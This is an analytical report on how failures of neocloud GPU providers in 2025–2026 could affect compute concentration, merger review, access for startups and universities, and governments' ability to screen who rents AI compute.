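CoreWeave had 850 megawatts of active capacity. If it got as much computing from each megawatt as OpenAI did, it owned nearly 800,000 H100 equivalents, or 4% to 5% of the world total. Epoch regards neoclouds as probably the most important owners after the hyperscalers, and there are dozens of them besides CoreWeave. It seems plausible that all neoclouds together owned 10% to 20% of the world total, but this is a guess.

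There is no reliable public figure for how much of that capacity hyperscalers and frontier labs rent. Structure Research's *Market Share Report*, which costs $9,500, compares owners with users. Contracts suggest the share is high, at least among the largest neoclouds. Microsoft provided 62% of CoreWeave's revenue in 2024, according to the company's share-sale prospectus, and Microsoft and Anthropic account for nearly all of Nscale's contract book. *Neoclouds and the Three Business Models* (Bajarin, 2026) reports a contract worth up to $27 billion between Nebius and Meta and one worth $9.7 billion between IREN and Microsoft. Small neoclouds that rent by the hour probably have a much wider mix of customers, but they own fewer chips.

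### Measuring the change with a concentration index

Competition authorities often measure concentration with the Herfindahl index, which is the sum of the squares of each company's percentage market share. A monopoly scores 10,000, and a market split equally among ten companies scores 1,000.

In an illustrative market, five large owners hold 20%, 18%, 15%, 12% and 10% of the chips, and ten neoclouds hold 2.5% each. The Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which is the sum of the squared shares, is about 1,256, with 1,193 from the large owners and 62.5 from the neoclouds. If the five absorb the neoclouds in proportion to their own size, the index rises to about 2,121, which is equivalent to going from about eight equal owners to fewer than five.

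Now suppose the five already rent all the neoclouds' chips in the same proportions. If the index is based on who holds the right to use the chips, it is 2,121 both before anyone defaults and after the five buy the chips.

The right-hand column below repeats the exercise with rough real shares. Epoch's figures give Google 25% and Meta about 10%. The other three hyperscalers together have 36%, which the example splits into 17% for Microsoft, 12% for Amazon and 7% for Oracle, based loosely on their Nvidia purchases and on Amazon's own chips. The example also assumes neoclouds own 15%.

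| What happens | Illustrative market | Rough shares, end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing; index by owner | 1,256 | About 1,250 |
| The five largest owners absorb the neoclouds | 2,121 | About 1,790 |
| The neoclouds merge into one company | 1,818 | About 1,450 |
| Thousands of small buyers take the neoclouds' chips | About 1,193 | About 1,230 |

If the five took over the neoclouds completely, the Herfindahl-Hirschman index of market concentration would be about 1,600 assuming the neoclouds owned 10% of AI compute, and about 2,040 assuming they owned 21%. US authorities call a market highly concentrated above 1,800, so the available data are not enough to tell whether the takeover would cross that threshold.

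The choice of market matters even more. The five frontier labs in Epoch's estimates would add only about 330 points to an index covering everyone who uses AI compute, but the index for a market of those labs alone would be about 2,220. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, puts the index for cloud platforms at 1,410 and cites several economists who warn against treating such numbers as a direct measure of market power. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) found that competition in cloud services was not working well and called for further investigation of Amazon and Microsoft, according to DCD's *"Competition is not working well," says UK CMA concluding cloud market investigation*.

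### Who buys the next chips

Who can afford new chips may affect concentration more than who takes over the old ones. Epoch estimates that the world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025. If it tripled again while neoclouds holding 15% of the total bought nothing, their share would fall to 5% even if none of them defaulted. Lenders' reluctance to finance new chips could therefore concentrate ownership faster than bankruptcies would.

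Neoclouds probably wouldn't stop buying chips altogether, because they could still borrow against contracts with customers like Meta. But the same large customers would use those chips, so ownership would stay more spread out than use.

Use of AI compute was already becoming more concentrated for other reasons. In May 2026 Epoch estimated that OpenAI and Anthropic used 15% to 20% of working AI compute at the end of 2025. If they start at 20% and quadruple their compute each year while the world total triples, their share doubles in about two and a half years and passes 80% within five. Epoch offers this as a naive illustration, and few trends in AI spending have been steady for that long. Still, the two labs have signed contracts for far more capacity than they have. Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026) counts 26 gigawatts in OpenAI's disclosed deals, almost 14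 times what it used at the end of 2025, and most of that capacity didn't exist yet.

Neocloud failures could slow these labs as well as their smaller competitors. Anthropic, for instance, was counting on sites that Nscale and Lambda had not yet finished.

### How merger law would treat a rescue

In 2026, companies in the United States must generally notify the authorities before completing a purchase worth more than $133.9 million. They must then usually wait 30 days, or 15 if a bankrupt company is selling the assets under court supervision. Lenders that take chips after a default usually don't have to notify the authorities, but a hyperscaler that later buys the chips from them may have to.

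Under the 2023 Merger Guidelines, US authorities presume that a merger is illegal if it raises the Herfindahl index by more than 100 points and either leaves it above 1,800 or gives the merged company more than 30% of the market. The increase is twice the product of the two companies' shares. In the illustrative market, if the owner with 20% bought a neocloud with 2.5%, the index would rise by exactly 100, to 1,356, so the presumption wouldn't apply.

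A series of small rescues could therefore add up to a large increase in concentration. Suppose each of the five large owners buys one neocloud and then a second, and the smallest owners go first in the second round. The index ends at 2,068, but only the last two of the ten purchases trigger the presumption. The guidelines let the authorities consider a series of purchases as a whole, but they would have to notice the pattern early enough to act.

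The authorities could also object to a purchase that hardly changed the index. If Google bought a neocloud that rented chips to OpenAI, it would control part of a competitor's supply. The authorities might require Google to honour the existing contracts and offer renewals on fair terms.

A buyer might respond with the failing-firm defence, which lets an otherwise illegal merger go ahead if the target would have disappeared anyway. The US guidelines set three conditions:

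- The target is very likely to fail.
- It has little or no prospect of reorganising successfully.
- It has tried in good faith to find a buyer that would do less harm to competition, and there isn't one.

CoreWeave would have trouble meeting these conditions even if it defaulted. *CoreWeave (NASDAQ: CRWV) Credit Default Swaps Signal 68% Default Risk* (Prior, 2026) reports that in late November the price of insurance against a CoreWeave default implied a 68% chance of one within five years. But a company with profitable contracts and too much debt could probably reorganise in Chapter 11, in which case it wouldn't meet the second condition.

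The search for another buyer would be a bigger obstacle. The authorities treat any offer above liquidation value as a reasonable alternative, and define liquidation value as the most the assets would fetch for use outside the market. AI chips have very little value outside AI computing, so even a low bid from a small cloud company or a credit fund could defeat the defence. In a slump there might be no such bid, but hyperscalers would also be less interested in the chips.

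Buyers may get more help from *United States v. General Dynamics* (1974), in which the Supreme Court allowed a merger between coal producers partly because the target had already committed most of its usable reserves under long-term contracts. Its share of past sales therefore exaggerated its ability to compete in future. A neocloud that has promised all its chips to Meta for five years is in a similar position. The argument would be weaker if its contracts were about to end, or if it had the electricity and financing for new chips.

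The European and British rules are broadly similar, but the thresholds for review differ.

| Jurisdiction | When the authority can review a purchase | What a failing-firm argument must show |
|---|---|---|
| EU | Usually when the companies have combined worldwide sales above €5 billion and at least two have EU sales above €250 million each; other combinations also count | The target would soon leave the market, no less harmful buyer exists, and its assets would otherwise leave the market too |
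| UK | When the target has UK sales above £100 million, or the merger creates or increases a share of at least 25%; a further test covers buyers with a 33% share and UK sales above £350 million | The target would have left the market, and there was no less harmful buyer for the company or its assets |

An American neocloud with few European customers could fall below the usual EU merger thresholds even if its American data centres were very large. Britain's test for large buyers, in force since January 2025, could more easily cover a purchase by Amazon or Microsoft, because each receives, by the CMA's estimate, 30% to 40% of British spending on cloud infrastructure. The target would still need some connection with Britain.

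The EU's condition about assets would be particularly hard to meet for working chips, since lenders could rent them to someone else. A failing company's prospects can also improve while regulators review a deal. In April 2020 the CMA provisionally cleared Amazon's investment in the food-delivery company Deliveroo because Deliveroo seemed likely to fail during the pandemic. Deliveroo's finances then improved, and the CMA dropped that reasoning, although it eventually cleared the deal on other grounds. A neocloud's prospects could change just as quickly if rents or bond prices recovered.

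Financial investors would usually get merger approval more easily than hyperscalers. In November 2026 the European Commission used its simplified procedure to clear Macquarie, Ares and two other investors to buy joint control of Prime Data Centers, according to The Brussels Times' *EU clears data centre merger, citing limited impact on competition* (2026).

### Do long rental contracts escape review?

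Most deals to rent computing power probably fall outside US merger notification rules, which cover purchases of shares and assets but not ordinary contracts for computing services. A lease that lasts for most of a chip's useful life, or lets the customer buy the chip for a token sum, looks more like a purchase. But a three-year rental of a failed neocloud's cluster would normally go ahead without a waiting period.

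The authorities could still challenge the contract later under the general law against agreements that restrict competition. They would have to show that it harmed competition, and by then the customer might have used the chips for years. A contract that barred a neocloud from renting to anyone else would be easier to challenge than one that simply took up all the capacity in its data centre.

EU law is wider in principle, because it covers control of a business gained through a contract, including one for the right to use its assets, as long as the change is lasting. The European Commission might see a merger if Microsoft leased a failed neocloud's whole business and put its own managers in charge, but probably not if Microsoft only rented chips that CoreWeave continued to run.

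Britain has gone furthest in testing whether unusual AI deals count as mergers. In 2024 the CMA decided that it could review Microsoft's arrangement with the AI company Inflection, under which Microsoft hired most of Inflection's staff and licensed its technology. It then cleared the deal. The CMA decided that it could not review Google's partnership with Anthropic as a merger, because Google had not gained enough influence over Anthropic. A company that rented a failed neocloud's chips and also hired its engineers would be closer to the Inflection case.

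Hyperscalers therefore have a legal reason to rent as well as a financial one. If they took over failed neoclouds' capacity mostly by renting it, ownership statistics would change little, even though fewer companies would be deciding how to use that capacity.

### Could failures produce stronger competitors?

A shake-out might also strengthen competition even as the index rises, by leaving a few stronger independent clouds. In the illustrative market, merging all ten neoclouds raises the index to 1,818 but creates a company with 25% of the chips, more than any existing owner. That company could borrow more cheaply than the ten could separately and offer labs a real alternative to Amazon or Microsoft.

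The historical evidence for this argument is mixed. Contrary Research observes that larger providers have tended to win in cloud computing, but thinks fast-growing demand and the special requirements of AI may make neoclouds more viable than earlier challengers. Hyperscalers also still need neoclouds. *Meta Compute* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Kan and Brookhart, 2026) reports that Meta contracted for more than five gigawatts of outside capacity in the first half of 2026. In *The Hyperscaler Capacity Partner Hierarchy*, Creative Strategies expects hyperscalers to keep using partners while they build more capacity of their own.

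That demand helps neoclouds survive but doesn't make them independent. A merged neocloud that rented most of its chips to Microsoft and Meta would have little left to offer their competitors. It would increase competition more if it kept a substantial share of its capacity for other customers, but that is difficult when lenders prefer long contracts with very large companies.

Failures could instead spread cheap chips among many new owners. Even with thousands of buyers, this would lower the index by 5% at most, because the ten neoclouds contribute only 62.5 points to it. If the five absorbed the chips, the index would rise by 69%. The effect would also fade as the world's stock of chips grew. If that stock kept tripling each year, chips that made up 15% of it at the time of the sale would make up less than 2% two years later.

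## Would smaller labs, startups and researchers gain or lose access?

Small customers would probably gain if neoclouds failed because demand for AI chips had weakened, since rental prices for chips would already be falling. They would probably lose if lenders withdrew while demand was strong, because neoclouds would then build fewer clusters and large labs would take most of the remaining capacity. In either case, a customer that had paid a failed neocloud in advance could lose most of the money. Governments and universities might be able to buy some chips cheaply, but running them for a few years could cost more than buying them.

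### Why the reason for the failures matters

A default changes who owns a neocloud's chips but doesn't by itself change how many there are. After any handover, rental prices depend on how many customers want chips and how many new clusters other companies are building.

The first possibility is that AI companies' sales disappoint and they rent less computing power. Rents would then fall, the weakest neoclouds would be unable to pay their lenders, and the survivors would compete for customers. The market before late 2025 was a mild version of this. SemiAnalysis describes neoclouds with plenty of spare GPUs bidding against one another to keep them in use. In June 2025, *Neoclouds vs. Hyperscalers* (Bajarin, 2025) reported that many customers were asking for shorter commitments. Prices for one-year H100 contracts reached their low in October 2025, when $1 million bought about 590,000 GPU-hours,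 compared with about 420,000 the following April.

Some small customers could not take advantage of a slump. Many startups depend on venture capital, and investors would probably be reluctant to fund AI companies just when GPUs were cheap. University researchers with fixed grants, and businesses with income from other sources, would gain more than these startups.

If customers still want chips but neoclouds can't borrow to buy them, existing clusters keep running under their old owners or new ones, but planned clusters aren't built and rents rise. Something like this happened in early 2026 for a different reason. Memory prices soared, server makers raised their prices by even more, and some operators delayed or abandoned new clusters. SemiAnalysis thinks this tightened the rental market further. Rents for H100s on one-year contracts rose 15% to 20% in a few weeks that February, although demand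 was growing so fast that the abandoned clusters may explain only a small part of the rise.

Small customers would bear more than their share of such a shortage, because they mostly rent what remains after large customers have signed long contracts. In a hypothetical market of 100 GPUs, large customers use 80 and small ones rent the other 20. Neoclouds plan to add 15 for the large customers and 5 for the small ones, but lenders will finance only the 15. The total is then 115 instead of 120, about 4% below plan, but small customers have 20% fewer GPUs than planned. If large customers outbid them for another 5, small customers are left with 15, fewer than they started with.

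Large labs were already competing for shorter contracts in spring 2026, according to SemiAnalysis. They were also renewing contracts for older H100s, so those chips weren't passing down to smaller users the way many people had expected.

### What a half-price GPU changes

Cheap chips don't necessarily mean cheap rents. Suppose a GPU costs $50,000, including its share of the server and network, and customers use it 85% of the time for five years. That is 37,230 hours of use, so the purchase price comes to $1.34 an hour. If the neocloud fails after 18 months and somebody buys the GPU for $25,000 with 3.5 years of use left, the new owner's purchase price comes to $0.96 an hour.

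The table adds interest at 10% a year and assumes that space, power, staff and repairs cost $0.80 for each hour a customer uses the GPU.

| Cost per hour of use | Bought new for $50,000 | Bought after 18 months for $25,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Purchase price alone | $1.34 | $0.96 |
| With interest | $1.77 | $1.18 |
| With interest and running costs | $2.57 | $1.98 |

Halving the purchase price therefore cuts the full cost by only 23%. The new owner could stay in business charging $2.20 an hour, a rent that would bankrupt the first owner. But if other companies were getting $4 for the same GPU, the new owner would charge about $4 too and keep the difference.

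The first owner's higher costs don't keep rents up either. Once it has bought the GPU, it is better off renting it out at any price above $0.80 than switching it off. Its debts may bankrupt it, but it can't charge more than its rivals because of them. In a slump, rents could fall far before anybody defaulted.

The discount matters more to investors who want their money back quickly. Powerloom's *The First Fissures* assumes that an H100 costs $40,000, is in use 70% of the time and must recover its cost in 2.5 years. Its owner would need about $2.60 an hour, plus the cost of power and cooling. Neoclouds were getting $2.74 an hour for completed H100 rentals in mid-October 2026, according to EconoTimes, so an H100 bought at full price would have missed that target once power and cooling were included. At half price, its owner would need only $1.30 an hour before those costs.

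Small customers could benefit if a buyer got the GPUs cheaply, because the buyer could afford to leave some idle. McKinsey estimates that a neocloud's returns flatline if customers use its chips less than 80% of the time, so neoclouds have a strong reason to prefer one large tenant to hundreds of customers who come and go. But the half-price GPU in the example, used 50% of the time, has a purchase cost of $1.63 per hour, the same as a new one used 70% of the time. Its owner could afford to rent it out by the day or the week. A lender that had taken over the chips might still prefer a single tenant, because it would need fewer people to find and support customers.

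A neocloud bust would leave behind equipment with a shorter life than the telecoms bust of the early 2000s did, though optimists compare the two. In the telecoms bust, buyers picked up fibre-optic networks such as Global Crossing's for a small fraction of their cost, and internet companies later used the surplus cable to carry video and other traffic cheaply. A fibre can last 25 years or more, and it carries more data each time its owner replaces the equipment at the ends. Waiting two years for customers uses up 8% of a 25-year life, but 57% of the 3.5 years left to the GPU in the example. Old chips may last longer than that, since SemiAnalysis found customers renewing H100 contracts in 2026 at the rents they had agreed two or three years before, in some cases until 2028. Even so, cheap chips would mainly help people who were ready to use them straight away.

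### What small customers could get in 2026

Neoclouds became popular with startups because they were cheap and flexible. McKinsey found that they charged as much as 85% less for GPUs than hyperscalers did. If neoclouds stopped serving small customers, some of those customers would have to pay the hyperscalers' prices.

Renting chips had become much less flexible by the middle of 2026. When SemiAnalysis tried to find 64 H100s or H200s in the spring, half the providers it asked had none left. CoreWeave raised its prices by 20% and its minimum contract from one year to three, according to Tunguz (2026). By July, Nishball and colleagues knew of only a few neoclouds that still offered one-year rentals, and some of those wanted up to 100% of the rent in advance. Runpod, a cloud company that competes for the same customers, said providers were also reserving the right to interrupt short rentals.

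A full prepayment could cover the cost of building the cluster. The customer was in effect lending the neocloud the price of the chips, usually without the claim on them that a bank would demand. Startups that couldn't pay that much had to accept fewer GPUs, less suitable ones or a start date far in the future.

As startups' older two- and three-year contracts expired, cloud companies could offer a more expensive contract or give the capacity to another customer, according to Digital Today, a South Korean technology site relaying a report from The Information. The venture capital firm General Catalyst responded by considering a shared pool of GPUs for the companies it backs. Collide, which develops AI agents, decided to buy its own GPUs, which costs more at the start but means it can keep them without renewing a contract.

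The evidence from late 2026 is mixed. Scott (2026) reported in *Nebius (NASDAQ: NBIS) Hikes AI Compute Prices* that Nebius raised its hourly rates for four Nvidia models by 17% to 21% from 1 October. But the brokers' reports in The Information described startups with surplus servers. On 7 December, EconoTimes reported in *Musk Says Large, High-Speed GPU Cluster Rents Rise* (2026) that Elon Musk thought rents were rising sharply for large clusters with fast networks but falling for clusters of fewer than 5,000 GPUs that didn't need such networks.

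Musk's company rents out very large clusters, so he benefits if people believe they are scarce. Still, if he is right, the split would help university groups and startups that run many small jobs. It would not help a small lab that wanted to train a large model, because the lab would need the same fast networks as its bigger rivals.

The effect on access would also depend on which neoclouds failed. If lenders withdrew, the companies that rent by the hour to small customers would probably fail before those that mostly serve hyperscalers, unless Nvidia backstopped them.

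### What happens to a prepayment

If a neocloud in Chapter 11 keeps a customer's contract, the customer's prepayment keeps its full value. If the neocloud rejects the contract, the customer normally becomes an unsecured creditor for the unused part of the prepayment and may get nothing back. Fortune (2022) described this risk when several cryptocurrency companies failed.

Compute North's bankruptcy shows how a customer's machines and deposit can fare differently. Marathon Digital had about $50 million in operating deposits with the company, mostly security deposits and prepayments for two sites, according to ABI, an American association of bankruptcy professionals. The Block's *Compute North files for Chapter 11 bankruptcy* reports that the company told the court it expected to have nothing left for unsecured creditors, but said it planned to keep serving customers. The company made that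 forecast the day it filed, so it doesn't establish what Marathon eventually recovered.

Suppose a startup pays $12 million in advance for a year of computing, and the neocloud fails after three months and rejects the contract. The startup is owed $9 million. If unsecured creditors get 40 cents on the dollar, it receives $3.6 million, possibly a year or more later. Meanwhile, it has to pay another provider for the nine months of computing it still needs. If it had paid monthly, it would have lost about $1 million at most.

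Paying early for a discount may not be worth this risk for a startup, even if the discount exceeds the average loss. On average, half of the $12 million is unused during the year, so a failure would cost the startup about $3.6 million. If the chance of failure is 10%, the average loss is $360,000, or 3% of the contract. An investor with a hundred such contracts could accept a 5% discount for that risk, but a startup with only one might not survive the loss.

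Customers can ask for an escrow account, in which a third party holds their payment and releases it as the neocloud delivers the service. But a neocloud that needs the money to buy the chips will refuse. It is more likely to agree to quarterly payments that begin when the GPUs start working. A customer who gets a refund just before the bankruptcy may have to return it, because US law lets a bankrupt company recover many of the payments it made to creditors in the 90 days before it filed.

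### Stored data and running jobs

Customers normally still own their data when a cloud company fails, but they can't retrieve it unless somebody pays for electricity, network links and staff. On 17 September 2013, the American storage company Nirvanix emailed its customers to give them two weeks to move their data (InfoQ, 2013). It later extended the deadline to 15 October and filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy before that date.

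The British data-centre company 2e2 went into administration in January 2013. Its administrators asked customers for £960,000 and warned that services might stop immediately if they didn't agree to pay by 8 February. The money would keep the data centre running only until 15 February, according to ChannelBiz's *2e2 Admins Ask Customers To Cough Up* (2013). But the administrators acknowledged that moving all the data could take up to 16 weeks, in a letter quoted in Computer Weekly's *2e2 datacentre administrators hold customers' data to £1m ransom*.

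Two later failures went better because the companies received financial support. Internet Policy Review's *Who governs AI infrastructure when its financing fails?* describes how the British government supported UKCloud, which served public bodies, and how lenders supported the American data-centre operator Cyxtera.

| Company | Who was asked to pay for continued service | What happened to customers |
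|---|---|---|
| Nirvanix, 2013 | Customers had to leave instead | They had two weeks to move their data, later extended to four |
| 2e2, 2013 | Customers: about £40,000 from each of the 20 largest and £4,000 from each small one | They had to commit the money within days or risk losing service |
| UKCloud, 2022 | The government, which provided £20 million and covered some other costs | They moved to other suppliers before services ended, reportedly without unexpected disruption to public services |
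| Cyxtera, 2023 | Some existing lenders, which committed up to $200 million | The company reported no interruption |

A large neocloud would probably follow Cyxtera's path, since its lenders have a lot to lose if the chips stop running. A small one with little worth saving could end up like Nirvanix. The EU's Data Act requires cloud companies to remove obstacles to switching and help customers move, but these duties are hard to enforce against a company with no money or staff.

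For a customer training a model, the main danger is losing work since the last checkpoint, a saved copy of the model from which training can restart. A full checkpoint of a model with 70 billion parameters takes up about one terabyte, which the customer could copy to another company in about 13 minutes over a ten-gigabit-per-second connection. A petabyte of training data would take more than nine days at the same speed, and longer if every other customer were copying data too. Customers can guard against this by keeping a copy of the training data elsewhere from the start and sending each important checkpoint there.

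Holger Mueller, an analyst at Constellation Research, told Kulp that a customer using a neocloud only for training could move, with some delay, to another cloud that had capacity. A company running a live AI service would find this much harder, because its customers would notice an outage within minutes. Greg Clark of GDT suggested running the most important work with two providers at once, although he acknowledged this can be very expensive. A cheaper option is to keep a small copy of the service running elsewhere and rehearse switching to it.

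Customers should also check what their contract allows if the neocloud changes hands. A new owner might keep the price but reduce support, or close a site with little warning. Small customers rarely have the bargaining power to change these terms, but they can avoid storing their only copy of any data with a company whose contract lets it end service at short notice.

### Could governments or universities buy the chips?

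Public research programmes are small enough that one distressed cluster could make a big difference to them. The table gives their approximate size at the end of 2025, or at the latest earlier date available. For comparison, OpenAI alone was using the equivalent of about 1.74 million H100s at the end of 2025.

| Programme | Approximate size | Plans |
|---|---|---|
| US National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) | Its pilot began in 2024 with the equivalent of very roughly 5,000 H100s, some of it contributed by companies | A federal task force proposed spending $2.6 billion over six years |
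| EuroHPC, the EU's joint supercomputing programme | About 24,000 Nvidia GH200 chips in JUPITER, its largest machine, in Germany; several smaller machines elsewhere | "AI gigafactories" with about 100,000 advanced chips each |
| UK AI Research Resource | 5,448 GH200 chips in Isambard-AI, in Bristol; about 1,000 Intel chips in Dawn, in Cambridge | Twenty times as much capacity by 2030 |

A GH200 contains one GPU similar to an H100, so buying 10,000 used H100s would have roughly tripled the capacity of either the American pilot or the British programme.

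At $20,000 each, half Powerloom's figure for a new one, those GPUs would cost $200 million. The buyer would then have to pay to run them. The estimates below assume that the cluster needs 15 megawatts and that the buyer pays the same rent per megawatt as Fluidstack agreed to pay Cipher in Texas.

| Yearly running cost | Amount | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Data-centre space | $27 million | $1.8 million per megawatt |
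| Electricity | $11 million | 8 cents per kilowatt-hour |
| Replacement GPUs | $18 million | 9% fail each year, the rate McNulty gives, and each replacement costs $20,000 |
| Engineers | $10 million | 40 people at $250,000 each |

These costs add up to $66 million a year, or $231 million over 3.5 years, which is more than the GPUs cost. Warranties and repairs could reduce replacement costs, but the buyer would still need a large yearly budget. Research agencies often find it easier to get money for a new machine than for the staff and electricity to run it.

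The purchase could still be worthwhile. If researchers used the GPUs 85% of the time, each hour of use would cost about $1.65 before interest, 40% less than the $2.74 neoclouds were getting for H100s in October. At 60% use, which might be more realistic for a new public service, the cost would be $2.34 and the saving only 15%.

But such a low purchase price is most likely in a slump, when rents would also be low. If H100s were renting for $1.50 an hour, the government would save money by renting them, and it wouldn't be left with old chips. Lenders with an empty cluster might offer a good rate to a tenant that reliably pays its bills. A government that wanted to expand research computing quickly would probably do better to budget for one- or two-year rentals than to prepare to bid for clusters in bankruptcy.

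In a shortage, governments would compete with hyperscalers and frontier labs to rent or buy computing power. Governments could also be too slow to buy at a bankruptcy sale, because a large public purchase usually takes much longer than the sale does. Companies might also contribute less computing power to programmes like NAIRR, since paying customers would want it.

Universities might find small purchases easier. A used server with eight H100s would cost about $160,000 at the same price per GPU and draw about ten kilowatts, which many older server rooms can handle. Twenty of them would give a department 160 GPUs for $3.2 million. That is enough for experiments on smaller models, though not for training a frontier model, and the university could keep the servers running for as long as its researchers found them useful.

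## Would failures make it easier or harder to govern who uses AI compute?

Governments would probably find it easier to control who uses AI chips if a few large companies took over the failed neoclouds' clusters, and harder if hundreds of small owners did. The difference would be small at first, because in December 2026 US law required few checks on customers who rented chips inside the United States. A more immediate risk is that a company short of cash has good reason, in the months before it defaults, to accept a customer it would normally refuse.

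### What a cloud company can see and stop

Tracking compute is one of the few good ways for a government to find out who is training powerful AI models. Researchers can work anywhere and software is easy to copy, but a large training run needs thousands of chips in a building with a big power supply. Akimitsu summarises an argument from Sastry and colleagues (2024) that compute is unusually easy to govern because governments can detect, measure and withhold it, and because very few companies make the chips.

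Cloud companies give governments a more precise way to control who uses AI compute. A chipmaker can't easily find out who is using a chip it has shipped abroad, while a cloud company bills its customers every month and can cut one off without disrupting the others. ChinaTalk's *Can BIS Control the Cloud* contrasts this with the US ban on selling the best AI chips to China, which had to cover everyone there because officials couldn't tell one Chinese user from another.

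Janet Egan and Lennart Heim turned the idea into a proposal in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023). Cloud companies would follow rules modelled on those for banks, which must check who their customers are and report suspicious payments, but only for customers who rented enough compute to train a frontier model. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), by Heim and colleagues, gave cloud companies four jobs: protecting models from theft, keeping records, verifying what customers do and enforcing the rules. It argued that the companies could often recognise a large training run from the number of chips, the hours billed and the network traffic, without reading the customer's data or code.

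Suppose a company registered in Singapore asks a neocloud in Malaysia for 2,000 H100s for six months. A full check would go roughly like this:

1. The neocloud confirms the company's name, address and payment details, and who will use the account.
2. It traces the company's owners. If the ultimate parent is in Beijing, the Singapore registration makes no difference under US export rules.
3. It compares the order with a threshold. At 40% of their peak speed, 2,000 H100s would perform about 1.2 × 10^25 operations in six months. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk above 10^25.
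4. During the contract, it watches for new owners, much larger orders and signs that the customer is renting the chips to somebody else.
5. It reports customers who exceed the threshold or behave suspiciously.
6. It refuses the order, or cuts off access, if the answers don't hold up or the government denies a licence.

Resellers make the ownership check much harder. When Microsoft rented chips from CoreWeave for OpenAI's use, CoreWeave's customer was Microsoft. OpenAI's role was widely known in that case, but a neocloud that sells to a small reseller may not know who is using its chips.

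### The law in December 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls, proposed checks of this kind in January 2024. Its *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024) would have required American cloud companies to verify the identity of their foreign customers and report those who trained large AI models. Arnold & Porter's *Department of Commerce Proposes Rule on IaaS Product-Related Customer Identification* (2024) notes that the commerce secretary could have restricted customers from particular countries. Sidley's *Global Arbitration, Trade and Advocacy Update* (2024) adds that the checks would have extended to an account's ultimate owners, and that companies could have supplied foreign resellers only after making all reasonable efforts to ensure that the resellers followed the reporting rules too.

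The i2Coalition, which represents internet infrastructure companies, asked for a lighter approach in its *Comments of Internet Infrastructure Coalition* (2024). It wanted companies to be able to rely on customers' own certifications about their AI models. That would save a lot of work, but a customer with something to hide would sign a false certification.

The proposal was still unfinished in March 2025, according to *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in AGORA, a database of AI laws. It apparently never took effect. That January, President Trump had revoked the executive order that the proposal's AI reporting duties were based on. The identity checks were based on a 2021 order, so the revocation didn't remove their legal basis.

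The law on renting chips abroad changed much more. The law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) explains that the Bureau decided in 2009 and again in 2014 that providing cloud computing was not an export. A Chinese company that couldn't buy Nvidia's best chips could therefore rent them in another country. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) reported in May that Alibaba and ByteDance seemed to have trained their most advanced models mainly on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia.

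Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since 19 November, a company needs a licence to send advanced chips to an overseas data centre if it knows that the data centre will provide a significant amount of computing to a business with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. A data centre that later takes on such customers also needs a licence, and those already serving them have until 17 February 2027 to get one. The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose posts on social media.

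Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance", which is a chip's speed multiplied by the length of the numbers it works with. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is about 760 H100s. Renting that many would cost about $18 million a year at October's price of $2.74 per chip per hour.

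Because the rule works through chip exports, it appears not to cover a Chinese company that rents chips in Texas or Ohio. The Carnegie Endowment thought such rentals were probably happening too, but had much less information about them. It suggested that Chinese companies preferred to rent in other countries because Washington can collect intelligence more easily inside the United States.

The Remote Access Security Act could close that gap by requiring foreign entities to have a licence for the remote access itself (Bloomberg Government, *BGOV Bill Analysis*, 2026). The House passed the bill by 369 votes to 22 in January 2026 (The Lobby, *Remote Access Security Act*). In August, PolicySoup's *H.R. 2683 (119th) Passage Likelihood* still listed it in a Senate committee, and it will lapse unless the Senate passes it before the new Congress takes over in January 2027.

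Two other bills would do less to control who uses the chips. The Cloud Security Act, introduced in June, would let cloud companies report suspected misuse voluntarily, according to *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026). The Chip Security Act, introduced in 2025, would require exported AI chips to have a way of confirming their location. It had apparently not become law by December 2026.

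The government had also dropped broader plans. In March it withdrew a draft rule that would have required US approval for AI chip exports worldwide, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026). The November rule formally ended the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, a global licensing system that the government had never enforced. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on the CCP and sponsored the Cloud Security Act, called the new rule "an important step" in the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026).

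The EU's AI Act requires developers to notify the European Commission about models above the 10^25 threshold, but it doesn't require cloud companies to check who is renting the chips. Britain apparently doesn't require cloud companies to screen customers for AI compute either. China requires cloud companies to verify their customers' identities under a 2022 law against telecom and online fraud, but the law doesn't cover how much AI compute those customers use.

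### Hyperscalers, a few neoclouds or many small owners

If hyperscalers absorbed the failed neoclouds' chips, a regulator could supervise most rented compute by dealing with about five companies, which already have large legal and compliance departments. But customer screening doesn't cover a company's use of its own chips. When Google DeepMind trains a model on Google's chips, nobody outside the company screens the work. If a hyperscaler moved a failed neocloud's cluster to its own AI work, customer screening would no longer cover it, and the government would need rules for developers instead.

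A hyperscaler would also be screening its competitors. The records would show when a rival started a big training run and how many chips it used. A vaguely worded safety rule could also give the hyperscaler an excuse to delay that rival's order. This conflict already exists at SpaceX, which rents chips to its competitor Anthropic. A regulator could require separate staff for screening, written reasons for every refusal and a quick appeal to someone outside the company. These safeguards would help more against refusals than against delays.

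Under pressure to stop money laundering, many banks closed the accounts of money-transfer companies and of charities working in war zones, because checking these customers cost more than the accounts earned. A cloud company facing heavy penalties could turn away a small AI company in Kenya or Vietnam for the same reason. This would do much more harm if there were only five cloud companies to choose from.

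If only a few neoclouds survived, they might be easier to supervise fairly. They would be large enough to pay for proper checks, and most don't train frontier models that compete with their customers' models. But they would depend on a few very large customers and would not be eager to report them.

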